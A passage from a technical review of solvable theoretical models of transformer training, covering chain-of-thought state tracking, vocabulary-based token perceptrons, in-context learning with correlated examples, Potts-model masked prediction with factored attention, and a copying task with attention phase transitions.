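The models discussed so far contain only attention. *Learning Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought State Tracking in a Solvable Transformer Model* (Forner, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) follows an attention head and a simplified MLP as they train together. The task is to track a state through a series of operations, each a permutation of N possible states. Each sequence lists L operations, a starting state, and then the state after each operation.

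For example, let operation A swap states 1 and 2, and let B move 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Starting from state 1, A leads to 2 and B then leads to 3, so the sequence is A, B, 1, 2, 3. To predict each new state, the model needs the current state, which is the last token, and the operation to apply to it, which is always L tokens before that. Here L = 2, so the model reads the operation from two tokens back, which is A when the current state is 1 and B when it is 2.

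The attention head has to learn this fixed distance. Its scores depend only on how far apart two tokens are, because Forner and colleagues fix the embeddings and use rotary positional encodings, which rotate queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. The head outputs a weight for each of the G possible operations. The simplified MLP has a trainable N × N matrix for each operation. It sums these matrices using the head's weights and applies the result to the current state. The teacher has the same form, but with the exact permutation matrices and all attention on the correct token.

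Three order parameters describe the training:

- A is the average attention on the correct operation. It starts at 1/L.
- R is the average overlap of each trainable matrix with its own permutation matrix. It starts at 0.
- R′ is the average overlap of each trainable matrix with the permutation matrices of the other operations. It also starts at 0.

They follow the equations

dA/dt = c ε L A(1 − A)(R − R′)

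dR/dt = ε [ A + (1 − A)/G ]

dR′/dt = ε (1 − A)/G

where ε is the probability that the model still gives to wrong states, up to the learning rate, and c depends on the sizes and the initial weights. The first equation shows why attention has to wait. While R equals R′, the matrix of the correct operation is no more useful than any other, and attending to it brings no benefit. The difference R − R′ grows at the rate εA, which is slow at first because A is only 1/L.

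In this first stage, the matrices learn a mixture of the correct operation and the others. For example, if L = G = 10, R initially grows at a rate of 0.19ε and R′ at 0.09ε. Once R is clearly larger than R′, attention moves to the correct token, which makes R grow faster and stops the growth of R′. The part of the network closer to the output thus starts to learn first, as it did under SGD in the two-layer attention model.

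The numerical solutions agreed very well with the order parameters averaged over 100 simulated networks. The derivation is not rigorous. It replaces the network's outputs by their averages, treats all positions alike and approximates the size of the attention gradient.

The accuracy of the last state rises much more abruptly than the order parameters. If the model predicts each step correctly with probability p, and errors are spread evenly over the other states, the probability that the last state is correct is

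(N − 1)/N · [ (Np − 1)/(N − 1) ]ᴸ + 1/N

With N = 10 and L = 20, this gives 19% at p = 0.9, 82% at p = 0.99 and 98% at p = 0.999. Gradual improvement in single steps therefore looks like a sudden gain in the final answer. The formula reproduced the shape of the measured rise but predicted it slightly too early, because it kept the output variance at its initial value while the measured variance grew during training.

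## What changes when tokens come from a vocabulary or depend on one another?

Most of the models so far share two simplifications. The tokens of a sequence are independent Gaussian vectors, so one token carries no information about the next. The models also have no vocabulary, so any point in the d-dimensional space can be a token, whereas a language model reads and predicts entries from a finite list. Sagitova and colleagues tested their results with images of handwritten digits as the hidden directions, but the rest of each token was still independent Gaussian noise.

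The calculations rely heavily on both assumptions because they reduce each token to a few Gaussian numbers. Some solvable models drop one assumption but simplify something else instead.

### A perceptron for tokens

The token perceptron of Bocchi and colleagues keeps d and V finite and lets only the sequence length L go to infinity, at a fixed ratio n/L. It predicts one token from L others. Each position a has its own d × d matrix W_a, and the output is

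u = (1/√(Ld)) Σ_a W_a x_a

Every token is a vector of length 1. The teacher has random matrices and produces an output v, and the label is the possible token closest to the direction of v. The model has no attention matrix, and a token's contribution to the output does not depend on the other tokens, so the model cannot pick out a relevant token as a softmax layer does.

As a reference case, Bocchi and colleagues first allow any vector of length 1 as a token. The label is then y = v/|v|, the direction of the teacher's output v. To reproduce it, the student needs an output u whose d − 1 components perpendicular to y are all zero. Each of these conditions is a linear equation for the weights. For example, if d = 2 and y = (0.6, 0.8), the equation is 0.8u₁ − 0.6u₂ = 0.

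The student's output must also point along y, not opposite to it. This inequality does not help determine the weights, because the teacher satisfies it with a margin, so any student close enough to the teacher satisfies it too.

The student has Ld² weights, and their overall scale does not affect its prediction. The labels therefore determine the teacher once n(d − 1) reaches Ld², which gives the exact recovery threshold

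n/L = d²/(d − 1)

The threshold is 4 for d = 2 and about 11.1 for d = 10. At d = 1 the label is only a sign and provides no equation, so the threshold is infinite, as for the classical perceptron. The same kind of counting gave the threshold for full-width attention with softmax labels.

The replica method predicts the learning curve below the threshold for a student that minimises a version of cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting tokens, adapted to labels on a sphere. Simulations agreed with the predicted errors. The trained student reaches zero error at the threshold only if the inverse temperature in the loss goes to infinity. With random labels instead of a teacher, the student can store up to 2d² sequences per position, or two per weight, if its output only needs a positive component along each label. Gardner and Derrida found the same capacity per weight for the perceptron.

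### Labels from a vocabulary

Now let the tokens come from a fixed vocabulary of vectors z₁, …, z_V. The label is the entry with the largest dot product with the teacher's output. If that is entry k, the student learns only that

(z_k − z_j)·u > 0 for every other entry j

Each label gives V − 1 inequalities on the output v and no equations. The vocabulary divides the space of outputs into V regions, called Voronoi cells, and the label identifies the region but not the point inside it. With three vocabulary vectors at angles of 120° in a plane, each label narrows the direction of v to a sector of 120°, while a continuous label gives the exact angle. Because students close to the teacher can satisfy the same inequalities, no finite n/L determines the teacher exactly. Exact recovery is also lost when hardmax labels replace softmax labels in full-width attention.

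The discreteness of the input tokens matters much less. The output is a sum over many independent tokens, so it becomes Gaussian as L grows, and the inputs affect it only through the mean and covariance of the vocabulary vectors. This is another case of Gaussian equivalence, but it does not extend to the labels, where the shapes of the cells still matter at infinite L.

The labels are also more informative about some components of the output u than about others. Moving u slightly along a direction o changes the score of entry k, z_k·u, in proportion to z_k·o. If z_k·o is the same for every entry, all scores change equally and the label stays the same, but if it varies widely, a small movement can change which entry scores highest. The variance of z_k·o over the vocabulary is therefore a rough measure of how informative the labels are about that direction.

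Bocchi and colleagues calculated the overlap between the Bayes-optimal student and the teacher along each principal direction of the vocabulary. They used random vocabularies with d = 8 or 16 and V = 16 or 128. In all four cases, the overlap was larger in directions with more variance. Although the teacher has no preferred direction, the optimal student learns mainly the high-variance directions when it has few sequences, and it learns the others as n grows. The effect is strong when d is close to V. It nearly vanishes when V is much larger than d, because many random vectors spread almost evenly over all directions.

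Variance alone does not determine the order, because a direction with little variance can still matter if it separates two vocabulary entries that often compete. The formulas apply to any fixed set of embeddings, including those of a real language model, but Bocchi and colleagues evaluated them only for random embeddings. Real models also learn their embeddings together with the other weights.

The theory is approximate here because it keeps one overlap per output direction and treats all input directions alike. When d was smaller than V, students trained with cross-entropy had errors slightly above the predicted optimum, as they should. When d was at least V, some had errors below it, probably because the true optimal student learns more about input directions with high variance, so the approximation overestimates the optimal error.

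Two earlier conclusions still hold when tokens come from a vocabulary. The amount of data needed grows with the number of weights, as Ld², or as LV² if the vocabulary has fewer than d entries and so spans only part of the space. Ordinary training with cross-entropy also comes close to the optimum, as logistic regression does for the perceptron.

### When the examples resemble each other

The token perceptron's input tokens are still independent. *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption for linear regression from worked examples. Its tokens are Gaussian, with no vocabulary, and matching entries of tokens x_a and x_b have covariance K_ab/d, where the diagonal entries of K average 1.

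If the query is independent of the examples, the effect reduces to one number. The layer's estimate b of the task vector w is still correct on average, but the variance of its error in each entry increases from (1 + σ²)d/L to (k₂ + σ²)d/L, where

k₂ = (1/L) Σ_{a,b} K_ab²

This is the variance that a shorter sequence of independent examples would have, with length

L_eff = L (1 + σ²)/(k₂ + σ²)

Independent examples have k₂ = 1, and correlations make it larger. If the correlation falls as exp(−|a − b|/5), then k₂ is about 5.07, and at σ² = 0.01 a sequence of 1,000 examples is equivalent to about 199 independent ones. In simulations, the formula approximated both softmax and linear attention well. The conclusions about context length from the in-context learning section therefore still apply, with L_eff in place of L.

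This requires correlations that are short compared with the sequence. If they extend over a fixed fraction of the sequence, k₂ grows with L, and L_eff no longer increases in proportion to d. The theory's averages may then no longer converge, and errors in simulations differed from its predictions.

A query that resembles the preceding examples instead lowers the error. The reduction was modest for linear attention and much larger for softmax attention, plausibly because softmax can give most of the weight to the examples most similar to the query, whose labels are then good guesses for the query's label. No theory yet predicts the size of this reduction.

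### Predicting a masked token

Language data have both a vocabulary and dependent tokens. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model*, generate such sequences with a model from the physics of magnets. In a Potts model, each of L positions takes one of V values, which physicists call colours and which here stand for words or amino acids. Write s_i for the colour at position i as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The energy of a sequence is

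H = −½ Σ_{i,j} J_ij s_i·U·s_j

and its probability is proportional to exp(−βH). The L × L matrix J sets how strongly each pair of positions interacts, and the V × V matrix U sets which colours favour each other. The standard Potts model has U equal to the identity, so only equal colours interact.

The student's task is masked language modelling, which means predicting one hidden token from all the others. The correct answer is a softmax over the vocabulary:

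P(colour c at position i | the rest) ∝ exp( β Σ_j J_ij (U s_j)_c )

For example, if U is the identity, β = 1, and the hidden position interacts with a red token with strength 1 and a blue one with strength 2, the probabilities are 0.24 for red, 0.67 for blue and 0.09 for a third colour.

An attention layer whose weights depend only on positions and whose values depend only on tokens produces the same formula. Rende and colleagues call this factored attention. Its output for position i is

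h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_V s_j

and a softmax over the vocabulary turns h_i into probabilities. The two expressions agree if A is proportional to J and W_V to U. In the example, attention shares of 1/3 and 2/3 with a value matrix of three times the identity give the same probabilities. Attention shares cannot be negative, though, so a single head can match J exactly only if all its interactions have the same sign.

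Training this layer on masked tokens is also equivalent to pseudo-likelihood, an established method for estimating J and U from data. Pseudo-likelihood avoids summing over all possible sequences, which number about 10²⁶ for L = V = 20. Its estimates, and therefore those of factored attention, are guaranteed to converge to the true parameters as n grows.

Rende and colleagues compared three networks on 3,000 sequences with L = V = 20, a matrix J of zeros and ones, and a random U. One standard transformer block, with attention and an MLP, did not reach the lowest possible test loss, and its attention matrix only partly resembled J. Three blocks did better, but no single attention matrix in that network corresponds to J. One layer of factored attention reached the lowest possible loss and recovered J. Mixing token content back into the scores and positions back into the values raised the loss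 at every strength they tried.

The correct weights in this task depend only on position, so scores that also depend on content add variation that is absent from the data, much as in the positional solution of Cui and colleagues. The result therefore does not show that factored attention is better in general. Rende and colleagues do cite some practical support for factored attention, a finding by Bhattacharya and colleagues (2020) that one factored layer matched a deep transformer on protein sequences.

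### A learning curve without a separate teacher

To calculate how many sequences the layer needs, Rende and colleagues had to give up the vocabulary. They replaced each token with a single Gaussian number, set U to the identity and used a squared loss. The L numbers have the inverse covariance matrix νI + Ω/√L, where Ω is a random symmetric matrix and ν is greater than 2. The masked entry is then

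m_i = −(1/(ν√L)) Σ_{j≠i} Ω_ij m_j + noise of variance 1/ν

One row of the interaction matrix acts as the teacher, and the student is ridge regression with L unknowns. The noise comes from the sequence itself, so the researcher cannot set its strength independently of the inputs.

The replica method gives the test loss when n and L go to infinity at fixed n/L, and simulations averaged over 30 data sets matched it. With weak regularisation, the loss rises from the first examples, peaks at the interpolation threshold n = L, and then falls, which is double descent without the initial descent. Because ν is greater than 2, the unpredictable part of the masked entry always has a larger variance than the predictable part, so a student that fits every label fits more noise than signal at first.

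Rende and colleagues describe the later decay as (n/L)^(−1/2). In the limit of no weight decay, however, the problem is ordinary least squares, and for α = n/L above 1 its loss is

(1/ν) · α/(α − 1)

The gap to the unavoidable loss 1/ν therefore closes faster, as 1/α.

A factored layer trained on the original Potts sequences, with the vocabulary and a cross-entropy loss, also showed the initial rise and the peak. The peak occurred at a different n/L because cross-entropy has a different interpolation threshold. A finite vocabulary thus preserves the overall shape of the learning curve but changes its exact values.

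### Copying the previous token

The copying task of Lavie and colleagues, introduced earlier for its first-order transition, combines a vocabulary with a trainable attention matrix. The tokens are drawn independently and uniformly from the vocabulary. The label at each position is the preceding token, except at the first position, where it is the last token. Copying the preceding token is the first step of an induction head, a circuit that completes repeated patterns, for example by predicting B after "A B … A".

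Lavie and colleagues integrate over all the weights of the network, which leaves a probability distribution over attention matrices. By symmetry, they look for the most probable matrix among combinations of two patterns:

A = c₁ 𝟏/L + c₂ S/√L

where 𝟏 is the matrix of ones, which attends to all tokens equally, and S attends only to the preceding token. The strengths c₁ and c₂ are the order parameters. The scalings in this table hold for long sequences:

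| | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| With very few sequences | No attention | Uniform attention |
| Uniform attention appears | Continuously, at n of order V² | Present from the start |
| Copying appears | Gradually, at n of order L^(3/2) V^(1/2) | In a jump, at n of order L log² L |
| Predicted n at L = 25, V = 5 | 23, then 322 | About 300 |

Softmax attention learns to copy abruptly because the penalty for small changes to its scores outweighs their benefit. When all 25 scores are equal, the preceding token gets 1/25, or 0.04, of the attention. Raising its score by 1 increases this share only to about 0.10, and a share of 0.9 requires a score about 5.4 higher than the others. The penalty comes from the prior, which acts like weight decay, and grows with the square of this difference. The benefit comes mainly once the difference is large, so a weak and a strong copying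 solution can compete. Linear attention can increase the share directly because it has no exponential.

In the limit of long sequences, softmax attention needs less data than linear attention to learn to copy. At L = 25, the logarithm cancels most of this advantage, and the two thresholds are almost equal.

The first stage of linear attention depends largely on the vocabulary. A label is a vector with a single 1, so a network that outputs zero has a squared error of 1. Averaging all 25 tokens reduces the error to 0.77. Of this 0.23 reduction, 0.2 comes from the nonzero average frequency of the five tokens in the vocabulary. Gaussian tokens with zero mean have no such average, so this stage would probably be weak for them.

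To test the theory, Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks with d = 10,000 at each of 14 training set sizes between 1 and 800. They used Adam and then a noisy form of gradient descent that samples from the Bayesian distribution. The measured order parameters followed the predictions for both kinds of attention. When they varied L with V fixed at 5, and V with L fixed at 25, the drops in the loss followed the predicted boundaries.

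The tests have some weaknesses. For linear attention, the reported Adam results leave out runs that ended in a higher minimum. The sampling runs started from Adam's solutions, so they do not independently confirm which minimum is most probable. The onset of uniform attention is also uncertain, since the formula gives 23 sequences but the paper reports about 100 in its experiments.

The jump between two attention patterns, which Cui and colleagues found with Gaussian tokens, also occurs with a finite vocabulary. It depends on the activation function, since linear attention learns the same task gradually. Lavie and colleagues leave open whether the jump would change with dependent tokens, such as natural text, or with a second attention layer that uses the copied token.
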